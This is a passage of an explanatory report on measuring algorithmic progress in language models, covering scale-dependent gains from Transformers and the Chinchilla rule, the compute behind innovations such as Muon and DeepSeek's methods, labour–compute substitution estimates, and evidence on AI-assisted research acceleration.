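If the exponents a and b are equal, the last factor is 1 and the gain is scale-invariant. For example, if both exponents are 0.1, a new method that lowers the coefficient from 50 to 46.65 has a gain of 2 at every amount of compute. If the exponents differ, the gain is scale-dependent. For example, if the old method has an exponent of 0.08, the new one has 0.1, and the two tie at 10^15 FLOP, the gain grows in proportion to C^0.2.

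| Compute used by the old method | Scale-invariant example | Scale-dependent example |
|---|---|---|
| 10^10 FLOP | 2 | 0.1 |
| 10^15 FLOP | 2 | 1 |
| 10^20 FLOP | 2 | 10 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2 | 100 |

A researcher with only 10^10 FLOP would find that the second method needed ten times as much compute as the old one, and would probably drop it.

### The 22,000-fold estimate

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted a formula to 231 published models from 2012 to 2023, tested on Wikipedia articles and old newspaper text. In the formula, the loss depends on the number of weights and the amount of training text. The formula represents better algorithms by making the contribution of each weight and each word grow exponentially over the years.

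Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a plausible range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extending such a rate from 2014 to 2023 gives a gain of about 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues quote the same figure for 2012 to 2023, the years the data cover. Training compute grew about a million-fold from 2014, so Ho and colleagues concluded that scale had contributed more than algorithms.

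They were cautious about the 22,000 figure. They observed no gain as large as 10,000 in their data, and they warned that recent methods might bring little or no benefit in very small models. They also tried formulas in which the exponents changed over time, and these fitted the data almost as well as the one they chose. The data therefore don't rule out gains that depend on scale.

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who writes about AI safety, argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that well-known estimates of this kind are misleading. Suppose everyone switched from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018 and then changed only the size of their models until 2025. If the Transformer's advantage grew tenfold over that range of sizes, a method like Ho's would give an estimate of about 40 percent algorithmic progress a year, even though nobody had improved an algorithm since 2018.

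### Removing one improvement at a time

Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at MIT, tried to find the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They began with ablations, which replace one part of a system with an older version to see how much worse it does. They started with a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million weights and measured the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Newer choice | Older choice | Gain |
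|---|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each block of the network | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87 |
| AdamW | Gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Rotary codes for a word's position in the text | The codes of the original Transformer | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU units | GELU units | 1.17 |
| A simpler way of rescaling (RMSNorm) | Layer normalization | 1.09 |
| Newer schedules for the learning rate | Older schedules | under 1.05 |

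These gains overlap. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" Transformer that combined the older units, rescaling, position codes and learning-rate schedule. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern Transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. Compared with an LSTM, the modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient, not the predicted 21.7. The size of the overlap is uncertain because these comparisons use fitted curves. Individual training runs gave 2.7 for the retro comparison and 5.9 for the LSTM comparison.

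Some improvements were too hard to test in small models, so the team took estimates from other studies. These were a factor of 2 for mixture of experts, a design that runs only a few parts of a large network for each word, up to 3 for better training text, and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into pieces. Multiplied by the measured 7.9, these factors give about 76, which is 290 times smaller than 22,000.

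### LSTM against Transformer

The team then trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes on the same web text. The LSTMs had 1.6 to 20.5 million weights and the Transformers 1.6 to 29 million. The team tuned the learning rate for each design and fitted a power law to the best results, with the irreducible loss fixed at 1.9.

The exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern Transformer. By the formula above, the Transformer's gain grows in proportion to C^0.28, so it nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. The gain was 7.9 at a loss of 3.4 above the irreducible level and 29 at the harder threshold of 2.5. Reaching the second threshold rather than the first takes about 98 times as much compute with an LSTM and about 27 times as much with a Transformer.

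Extending the curves to the compute that researchers used in 2017, the year the Transformer appeared, gives a gain of about 77. Ho and colleagues had estimated only 7.2, with a range of 3.3 to 45.7. Gundlach and colleagues attribute an estimate of 60 to them, but that number comes from a 2020 comparison of translation systems that Ho and colleagues quoted. Jasha Droppo and Oguz Elibol had already found in 2021 that Transformer speech models improve faster with scale than LSTM speech models, which supports the result.

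The retro Transformer's exponent was 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's 0.093, so Gundlach and colleagues treat the changes made since 2017 as scale-invariant. This is only approximately true, since even that small difference would nearly double the gain over a million-fold increase in compute.

### Two changes and 88 percent of the gain

The second scale-dependent change was a new rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised spending most of any extra compute on a larger model. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the model and the text should grow about equally, and they used this rule to train a model called Chinchilla. With 100 times as much compute, Kaplan's rule gives a model 29 times as large and 3.5 times as much text, while the Chinchilla rule makes each about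 ten times as large.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from switching from Kaplan's rule to the Chinchilla rule, taking Hoffmann's power law as correct. By their formula, the switch makes almost no difference at 10^19 FLOP. The gain is 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023, and about 18 at 10^24. The calculation assumes that developers followed the first rule and then the second, but whether they did is unknown for many models.

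The team combined the gains from the two changes with those from the smaller ones and extended them all to 2023 compute. Because gains multiply, the team used logarithms to measure each change's share of the total. For example, if gains of 2x and 8x combine to make 16x, the 2x counts for a quarter of the total and the 8x for three quarters.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
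| LSTM to Transformer, using Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixture of experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of this total, which is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho's 22,000. The team suggests that better data, many small improvements they did not test, or an error in the exponents could explain the difference.

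The estimate that the two changes account for 88 percent of the total gain is more reliable than the estimate of the total itself, 3,360. When the team made the difference between the two exponents 25 percent larger or smaller, while holding the loss at 10^16 FLOP at its measured value, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860, but the two changes still accounted for most of it.

The total has also changed between versions of the paper. The figures above come from the latest revision, which cites work from September 2026. In their ICML 2026 abstract, Gundlach and colleagues had accounted for a gain of 6,930 over the same period. An earlier version gave 21,400 for 2017 to 2025, according to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026). With compute held at 10^18 FLOP, the gain in that version was 155.

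People training small models have gained much less from new algorithms than the headline figures. At 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate perhaps a 20-fold gain over about ten years, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware expected from Moore's law over the same period.

The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline algorithm. If developers train the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer with more compute each year, their efficiency appears to grow by 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM. It does not grow relative to an ordinary Transformer, because mixture of experts is counted as a constant twofold gain.

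### The Chicago experiments

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues at XLab, the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory, had earlier divided algorithmic advances into two classes. Compute-independent advances help about equally at low and high compute. Compute-dependent advances help a great deal at high compute but little at low compute, where they can even do harm.

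They estimated from published results a gain of 20 to 50 for the Transformer and 7 to 11 for mixture of experts, and called both compute-dependent. They estimated gains of about 1.7 each for layer normalization and rotary position codes, which they called compute-independent. They then tested several methods in small versions of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019.

| Method | Their class | Gain, 50 million weights | Gain, 110 million weights |
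|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position codes | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, with FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Attention is the step in which a Transformer relates each word to earlier ones. FlashAttention does the same arithmetic while moving less data, so it saves time but not FLOP. Multi-query attention saves memory by sharing stored values, and sparse attention uses only some of the earlier words.

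The table fits the two classes less well than the team suggests. The compute-dependent methods became less harmful in the larger model, but their gains stayed below 1. The supposedly compute-independent methods also depended on scale, but in the opposite direction, since their combined gain of 3.5 fell by almost half when the model grew.

The reported losses for those two methods also conflict with their reported gains. In the larger model, multi-query attention reached a loss of 3.535 and sparse attention 3.418, both lower than the 3.542 of the model without them, so their gains should be at least 1 by the study's definition. If the losses are right, both methods went from hurting performance to improving it when the model roughly doubled in size, which would be stronger evidence for the team's theory than the team claimed.

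The experiments had other limits. The team trained each model for 50,000 steps, while full training takes about 600,000, and the two model sizes are too close together to show a trend. They did not test mixture of experts or compare a Transformer with an LSTM, so the claim that the largest advances depend on compute comes from other people's results. Josephson, a member of the team, used that claim in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) to estimate that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99 percent of the total gain.

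### Do researchers need very large experiments?

Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) challenges the idea that progress depends on very large experiments. Davidson argues that researchers might be able to predict how a method will perform at full size from much smaller tests. Davidson also notes that over the previous ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI computing, so fewer and fewer experiments close to that size were possible. If progress required such experiments, it should have slowed, but Davidson sees no sign that it did.

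Josephson replied that "small" experiments had grown. One at a leading laboratory may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, Nvidia's data-centre processors, which is far less compute than a full training run uses but far more than most researchers could use a few years earlier. Such experiments may be large enough to reveal a compute-dependent advance.

According to this reply, researchers can do without experiments near the largest size, but the absolute amount of compute matters. Gundlach's results also weaken Davidson's historical point. If much of the measured progress came from using the Transformer at larger scales, that progress could have continued at the same rate even while researchers found fewer new methods.

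### Small models, data and later training

Anson Ho, first author of the 2024 study, partly accepted the criticism of it in a 2026 essay for the research group Epoch AI. Ho thinks scale-dependent gains probably explain some of the measured progress, but is wary of relying on one paper with such small models. The LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, and the version Ho discussed extended the results to 10^23 FLOP. The pattern might change between those scales.

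The latest version stops at about 10^22 FLOP, still about 100,000 times the compute of the largest LSTM run. Even the gain of 29 seems to involve some extrapolation, because that run took about 10^17 FLOP by the six-FLOP rule, and the fitted curve reaches the harder threshold only at about 8 × 10^17.

The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers have spent years learning how to scale up Transformers, whereas Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They acknowledge that more tuning might improve the LSTM's exponent. On the other hand, their training sequences were only 128 tokens long, and Ho and colleagues had noted that longer sequences might favour the Transformer.

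The experiments also held the training text fixed. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better text accounts for most of what researchers measure as algorithmic progress. Llama 2 (2023) was trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages, whereas Qwen3 (2025) was trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, chosen to raise its scores on standard tests.

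In *pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han tried to separate the effect of model design from the effect of data. To test design, they replaced GPT-2's with that of OLMo-2, a much newer model. To test data, they replaced the 2019 collection of web pages linked from Reddit with a larger, carefully filtered collection from 2025. On what they call a naive reading, most progress from 2019 to 2024 came from better data.

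Data probably explains more of the improvement on tests of reasoning and knowledge than of Ho's figure of 22,000. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict Wikipedia and newspaper text, and training on mathematics problems would do little to improve those predictions. But their method couldn't distinguish better text from better use of the same text, so data may still account for part of the total.

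Byrnes broadly agrees with Gundlach but objects that the early version explained almost all of Ho's estimate without counting the methods that let models handle long texts, which should have contributed something. The latest version leaves a 6.5-fold gap that could include their contribution. Byrnes also doubts the estimated gain from splitting text into pieces, because it compares good practice with the odd choice of applying a method built for English to many languages.

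Gundlach and colleagues left out most training after a model has learned to predict text, including training to reason through problems. Forethought suspects that the gains from this later training also depend on scale, because a model must solve some problems before it can learn from its successes. No experiment has measured how these gains change with compute.

Mixture of experts might also be scale-dependent. Forethought cites one study that estimated a gain of 20 at 10^20 FLOP and another that estimated a gain of 7 at 10^22. The estimates differ, but both studies found that the gain grows with compute. If they are right, the 88 percent figure is too low. But Ho points out that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do.

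### What small experiments can hide

A group with little computing power may be unable to see that a method is good. If Gundlach's curves for the LSTM and the Transformer held at much smaller scales, they would cross at roughly 10^13 FLOP. A run of that size would have taken the early-1990s workstation about twelve days, and the LSTM would have done better in any shorter run. The curves come from runs above 10^16 FLOP, so the crossing point is a rough guess. But Karpathy's tiny Transformer did do worse than a convolutional network on the 1989 digit task.

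A better-equipped group could have seen the advantage. Bengio's 2003 news model took about 4 × 10^15 FLOP, and the Transformer's gain on the curves at that level is about sixfold. The largest of Gundlach's LSTM runs, which Ho considers small, would have taken the workstation more than 300 years.

Small experiments can also make a method look better than it is. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, says that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Forethought cites a study in which filtering the training text helped at low compute, but with enough compute it was best not to filter at all.

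Researchers ranked support vector machines and LeNet at a single size. Testing each method at several sizes is safer, but it takes more compute and requires careful tuning of each method at every size. The results can still mislead. Kaplan's group compared many sizes, but later researchers traced its mistaken rule partly to the small models it used. Within the range the group tested, its rule and the Chinchilla rule work almost equally well.

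Some good ideas are easier to recognize on large machines. Forethought imagines that nobody had invented the Transformer before 2026. Even a badly built one might then be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, compared with 1,000 times for a well-built one, and researchers would notice the gain without careful measurements.

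## How much computing does it take to discover a new algorithm?

The Google team that introduced the Transformer in 2017 trained all the models in its paper on one machine with eight graphics processors. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates that these experiments took 4 × 10^19 FLOP. Training OpenAI's GPT-3, a Transformer from 2020, took about 8,000 times as much.

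### Thirty-six innovations in language models

Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, studied whether limits on computing would slow the search for better algorithms. He listed 36 methods used to train Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Both developers released their models openly and described the training in detail. For each method, Barnett added up the compute used to train every model in the paper that introduced it, and noted the speed of the hardware. Speeds are in TFLOP/s, or trillions of FLOP per second. An H100 chip runs at about 1,000 TFLOP/s.

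| Innovation | Year | Total FLOP | Hardware, TFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (splits words into pieces) | 2015 | 9 × 10^18 | 23 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10^19 | 85 |
| ZeRO (spreads a model's training data structures over many chips) | 2019 | negligible | 50,000 |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6 × 10^20 | 2,540 |
| Chinchilla rule | 2022 | 1 × 10^23 | not known |
| Multi-head latent attention | 2024 | 1.6 × 10^23 | not known |

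Nine of the 36 methods used a negligible number of operations. Most of the nine produce the same mathematical result as the methods they replace, but more efficiently, so nobody has to train a whole model to check that it still learns. Testing them can still require many chips for a short time, as it did for ZeRO.

Among the other 27, the compute used grew 2.5-fold a year, with a plausible range of 1.9 to 3.4. The amount of computing a dollar could buy grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so the cost of the experiments behind a typical innovation roughly doubled each year.

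Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under a cap on compute or hardware. About half used no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, and about half needed no more hardware than eight H100s. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The catalogue is less encouraging for a small laboratory than the word "half" suggests. Nine of the innovations under the GPT-2 cap, nearly half, used negligible compute, and most of the rest are several years old. Seven of the eight innovations dated 2024 took more than 6 × 10^22 FLOP, over ten times GPT-2's training compute. The hardware figure has a similar weakness, since Barnett could find the hardware for only 23 of the 36 innovations, and none of those 23 dates from 2024. Barnett expects the median innovation of 2028 to use 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s if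 the trends continue.

A hardware cap also limits total computing much less than it seems to, because researchers can leave the machines running. Eight H100s running at 40 percent of their rated speed would perform about 10^23 FLOP in a year, dozens of times the compute used to train GPT-2.

The estimates count only the computing that the original papers reported. They leave out failed runs, early explorations, and the work that each paper built on. They also leave out most of the later tests at larger scale, which can take more computing than the discovery. For example, OpenAI's experiments on training a model to fill in missing text took 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP, and DeepSeek used another 8.6 × 10^22 to check that the method worked for its own models. The estimates also exclude methods that companies keep secret and everything that happens after a model has learned to predict text.

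The totals are therefore a lower bound on the compute that researchers used. The researchers could have needed less than these totals, because someone with less compute would have run smaller experiments and stopped the unpromising ones sooner.

### Experiments then and now

The winter figures below come from the six-FLOP rule used in earlier sections, and the modern ones from Barnett.

| Work | Year | What the figure covers | FLOP |
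|---|---|---|---|
| Zip-code network | 1989 | One training run | 6 × 10^10 |
| LSTM, 100-step gap | 1997 | 18 successful runs | 6 × 10^11 |
| LSTM, 100-step gap | 1997 | The same, plus 18 failed runs of backpropagation through time | at most 6 × 10^14 |
| LeNet-5 | 1998 | One training run | 2.5 × 10^12 |
| Transformer | 2017 | All models in the paper | 4 × 10^19 |
| Multi-head latent attention | 2024 | All models in the paper | 1.6 × 10^23 |

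The Transformer's experiments took more than 600 million times as much compute as the zip-code network, but this compares a whole paper's experiments with a single run. The two LSTM rows differ about a thousandfold because one counts the old method's failures. Including them reduces the ratio of the Transformer's compute to the LSTM's from about 70 million to about 70,000.

Training time changed much less. The zip-code network and LeNet-5 each trained for about three days. The smaller of the two main Transformers took 12 hours on eight chips, and the larger one took three and a half days. Researchers seem to choose experiments that finish within days on whatever machine they have, so the growth in the table comes largely from more powerful machines.

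The table is therefore little evidence of the smallest experiment that would have revealed each idea. Some evidence for the Transformer comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who found it clearly ahead of the LSTM in runs of at most 10^17 FLOP, or 0.25% of the compute used in the 2017 paper. But unlike the 2017 team, they already knew how to build a good Transformer. The 2017 team also had to convince readers, which meant beating strong translation systems on the standard tests, whereas a new method in 1989 had weaker rivals.

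Some of the growth is probably still necessary. When a gain depends on scale, an experiment that is too small shows nothing or gives a misleading result. The remaining gains may also get smaller as methods improve, and telling a 2 percent improvement from luck takes more runs than noticing that one network learns and another doesn't.

### Muon, from a speed contest to a trillion weights

The Muon optimizer is the best recent example of an algorithm discovered with little computing. Keller Jordan and several collaborators developed it in 2024 for a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun. Entrants compete to train a language model with about 124 million weights, the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a fixed loss in the least time on eight H100s. The first record was 45 minutes. By March 2026 contributors had cut the time to under a minute and a half.

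An optimizer turns gradients into changes to the weights. AdamW, the usual choice, handles each weight separately, whereas Muon treats a layer's weights as a matrix. Muon first accumulates the gradients with momentum into a matrix M. M usually acts strongly in a few directions and weakly in the rest, so an ordinary step would mostly change the layer in those few. Muon evens out the strengths before taking the step.

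The exact way to do this, a singular value decomposition, is slow on graphics processors. Muon instead scales M down and repeats a short calculation five times, using only matrix multiplications. The effect on each strength s (a singular value, in the language of linear algebra) is

new s = 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵.

Suppose M acts with strength 1 in one direction and 0.025 in another, a ratio of 40 to 1. After five rounds, the strengths are about 0.70 and 0.93. The strengths only need to be roughly equal. The extra arithmetic takes less than 1 percent of the training compute for typical language models.

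At 40 percent of the chips' rated speed, a 45-minute run takes just under 10^19 FLOP. A hundred trial runs would have taken less than 10^21, within Barnett's GPT-2 cap. The gain shows up in still smaller experiments. In another contest, for training a network to classify CIFAR-10 photographs, Muon lowered the record from 3.3 seconds to 2.6 on a single A100 processor. A 2.6-second run takes at most 8 × 10^14 FLOP, about what Hinton's group used for its digit network in 2006. The mathematics was available too, since David Carlson and colleagues had proposed a closely related update in 2015 and tested it on Boltzmann machines.

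Establishing that Muon worked in large models took far more computing. The Chinese company Moonshot AI reported in February 2025 that the original version lost its advantage in longer runs because some weights grew too large. Moonshot added a penalty on large weights and adjusted the step size to the shape of each matrix. It then trained a mixture-of-experts model on 5.7 trillion tokens (pieces of words), which took roughly 10^23 FLOP, as much as 10,000 contest runs. Later that year Moonshot used Muon to train Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights, and had to add another correction to keep the attention scores from growing out of control.

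Researchers dispute how much compute Muon saves at that size. Moonshot estimated that it needed about half as much as AdamW. In 2025, Kaiyue Wen and colleagues at Stanford carefully tuned both kinds of optimizer and found that the advantage of Muon and similar methods shrank from 1.4-fold at 100 million weights to 1.1-fold at 1.2 billion. Moonshot's figure may be larger partly because its AdamW was less well tuned. The contest can't be used to settle the dispute because its model stays the same size. It is better suited to measuring progress at a small fixed scale, as Hans Gundlach does in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*.

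### DeepSeek and the slower chips

DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with American export rules. The H800 does arithmetic as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with neighbouring chips at less than half the speed.

Several of DeepSeek's methods compensate for the H800's limited bandwidth between chips. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model whose parts sit on different machines, so each token has to be sent to the parts that will process it. DeepSeek limited each token to at most four machines, reserved some of each chip's cores for communication, and scheduled the work so that chips calculated while data was in transit.

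Multi-head latent attention saves memory when a Transformer writes text. A Transformer normally stores two sets of numbers for every earlier token to avoid recomputing them. With DeepSeek-V3's dimensions, that would be 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. DeepSeek's method instead stores a compressed list of 576 numbers and expands it when needed, which reduces storage 57-fold.

This is good evidence that a shortage can steer research, but weaker evidence that little computing is enough, because DeepSeek was not a small laboratory. Five of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue are DeepSeek's, and their published experiments used a total of 5 × 10^23 FLOP. Three of the five are among the five entries that used the most compute. The total is about a sixth of the compute DeepSeek used to train V3, and the company's widely quoted figure of 5.6 million dollars covered only that final run.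 When DeepSeek gave the figure in its report on V3, it warned that earlier research and experiments were excluded.

Barnett argues that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, which already have enough hardware for it. DeepSeek's record is consistent with that. But better algorithms did not fully make up for less computing. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek acknowledged that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models and attributed this to less training compute.

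### Can more researchers replace experiments?

DeepSeek's engineers used their labour to reduce the computing they needed. Economists measure how far one input can replace another in this way with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If labour becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to compute, a firm that minimizes its costs raises its ratio of compute to labour by σ percent. When σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and a firm can keep making progress by adding labour alone. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input eventually limits progress.

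Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine research compute K and labour L into a single quantity, research effort:

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)),

where γ sets the weight on compute. The formula doesn't work at σ = 1, where F becomes K^γ L^(1−γ). With equal weights and a fixed amount of compute, extra labour multiplies research effort as follows.

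| σ | Ten times the labour | A thousand times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Close to 0 | 1 | 1 |

AI systems would supply most of the extra labour, so the value of σ affects whether AI could speed up its own development without more chips.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If firms minimize their costs, then

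ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/r) + a constant,

where w is the wage and r the price of compute. Over the decade compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the firms used far more of it per person. This version gives σ = 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

The second version assumes that what researchers need is experiments close to the size of the largest models. The number a firm can run is

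E = x × (research compute / training compute),

where x allows for learning from smaller tests. A firm whose research compute is a third of its training compute can run only a third of a full-sized experiment, but if it can extrapolate from tests a thousandth of the size, it can run 333. With E in place of K, the estimate is σ = −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but zero is well within the margin of error. Taken literally, extra researchers would then add nothing unless the number of large experiments rose with them.

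Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Nobody had figures for research compute, so Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every firm and every year. This assumption weakens the second version most, as they acknowledge, because it fixes the number of frontier experiments throughout the data, so the regression cannot be used to estimate how firms respond when that number changes. The estimate of σ therefore depends only on how headcounts moved with relative prices.

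The ratio is also doubtful. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI used most of the computing it bought for research and development in 2024 on experiments and unreleased models. A wrong ratio wouldn't matter if it stayed constant, but there is no evidence that it did.

The first version's estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. Using only the years from 2020 lowers σ to 1.49 and doubles the standard error. Calculating the price of compute differently lowers it to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe all their checks as qualitatively similar to the main results, but a σ of 0.89 would make the inputs mild complements instead of substitutes.

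The computing needed depends heavily on how well small tests predict large ones. Meta chose the size of its largest Llama 3 model from experiments of at most 10^22 FLOP, then trained it with 3.8 × 10^25, nearly 4,000 times as much. Predicting how a known design will perform at larger scale is easier than predicting whether a new one will keep its advantage, as Muon's history shows. If researchers, or the AI systems that help them, got better at judging new designs from small tests, x, which Whitfill and Wu treat as fixed, would rise, and the same computing would yield more useful experiments.

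### AI agents in the speed contest

In 2026 developers began handing small-scale research to AI agents. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes an experiment by Prime Intellect, a company that trains open models and rents out computing. The company let two agents, built on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, work for two weeks on a branch of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of minutes. Entrants in this branch may change the optimizer, its schedules, the starting weights and a few other settings.

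Both agents beat the human baseline of 2,990 steps, and the better one reached 2,930, a 2 percent reduction. They used about 10,000 runs and 14,000 hours on H200s, chips about as fast as H100s for this kind of arithmetic. At 40 percent of rated speed, this is 2 × 10^22 FLOP, about 500 times what the Transformer paper used. The agents were using idle chips and had little reason to limit their use. Still, labour that cost almost nothing used a great deal of compute, as one would expect if the agents generated plausible changes faster than they could judge them without a test.

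Later models did better. In a comparison run by Prime Intellect, Anthropic's Fable 5 reduced the number of steps from a baseline of 3,290 to 2,726 in just under nine days, closing 82 percent of the gap to the human record of 2,600.

These agents searched a narrow space with a clear score and quick feedback. Such gains have not yet changed the overall pace of published work. In *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, looked for changes in trend in several public records. It found that the discovery of software vulnerabilities had sped up sharply, but the discovery of optimizations had not sped up dramatically. METR adds that laboratories may be making discoveries they don't disclose.

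### Evidence from inside Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, Anthropic gave a small METR team access to internal performance data, compute figures, staff surveys and about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and that it tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

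The doubling is a rough estimate. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026) explains why a doubling would imply a much larger increase in research labour. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as algorithms. If algorithms had supplied half the earlier growth and compute kept growing at its old rate, algorithms would have to advance three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for a range of two to three. Finding algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and σ is 1, progress rises with the square root of labour,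 so labour must rise by the square of the desired speedup, or four- to ninefold. Cotra raises this to perhaps tenfold because the easiest improvements are found first. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speedup at about twelvefold.

That calculation assumes that experimental compute kept growing at its old rate. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, doubts this, since a company whose researchers produce more ideas has a strong reason to buy more computing to test them. He uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute fixed, doubling progress takes 3.5 times the labour. If compute rises as much as labour, doubling both is enough. On this assumption, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. However, Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives rather than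 measuring it.

METR's statement about training compute doesn't settle whether Anthropic's experimental compute grew, because compute for experiments can grow while the final training runs stay the same size. Whether it grew also matters for estimating σ. If Anthropic doubled its progress with little extra experimental compute, labour and compute can't be near-perfect complements, contrary to Whitfill and Wu's second estimate. If it expanded both together, the doubling is consistent with almost any value of σ. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) still lists experimental compute as a possible bottleneck, if it and the capability of the models doing the research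 are strong complements.

Anthropic has begun to publish some of its own measurements. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) shares the company's curve of pretraining loss, the loss a model reaches on text before any later training. Jared Kaplan, whose group at OpenAI proposed the 2020 rule for dividing compute, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. The curve falls over time, as does a similar one OpenAI published a month earlier. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as the basis for limits on AI development. We also can't tell from the curve how much of the improvement came from new methods, or how much computing went into finding them, because better algorithms, better text and more training compute all lower the loss.

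Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories publish how they divide their computing, and includes a snapshot of the company's own figures. To test Tadepalli's argument, outsiders would also need such figures from before the acceleration began.

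## What does the winter imply for a slowdown in computing today?

AI companies are adding computing power far faster than laboratories did in the 1990s, but the spending behind this growth cannot keep multiplying for long. In the model from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), when growth in computing power slows, algorithmic progress slows in proportion. The winter is an obvious test of this model, because computing power grew slowly then and researchers still produced new methods.

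### A model of the slowdown

Whitfill and colleagues measure progress by METR's time horizon. This is the length of software task, in the time a skilled person would need, that an AI agent completes half the time. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. They assume that the time horizon Y depends on training compute C and an algorithmic multiplier A:

Y = F(A × C).

A is how many times further each FLOP goes than it did with the methods of some starting year. F is the function that turns the product into a time horizon. A second equation, borrowed from the economics of research, describes how A grows:

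dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

Here dA/dt is the speed at which A rises and E is experimental compute. The exponent λ sets how much extra experiments help. If λ is 1, doubling E doubles the speed, and if λ is 0.5, doubling E raises it by 41 percent. The exponent β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth of A ∝ E^λ / A^β.

With E fixed, growth falls as A rises. Growth can stay steady only if E^λ rises as fast as A^β, so

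growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E.

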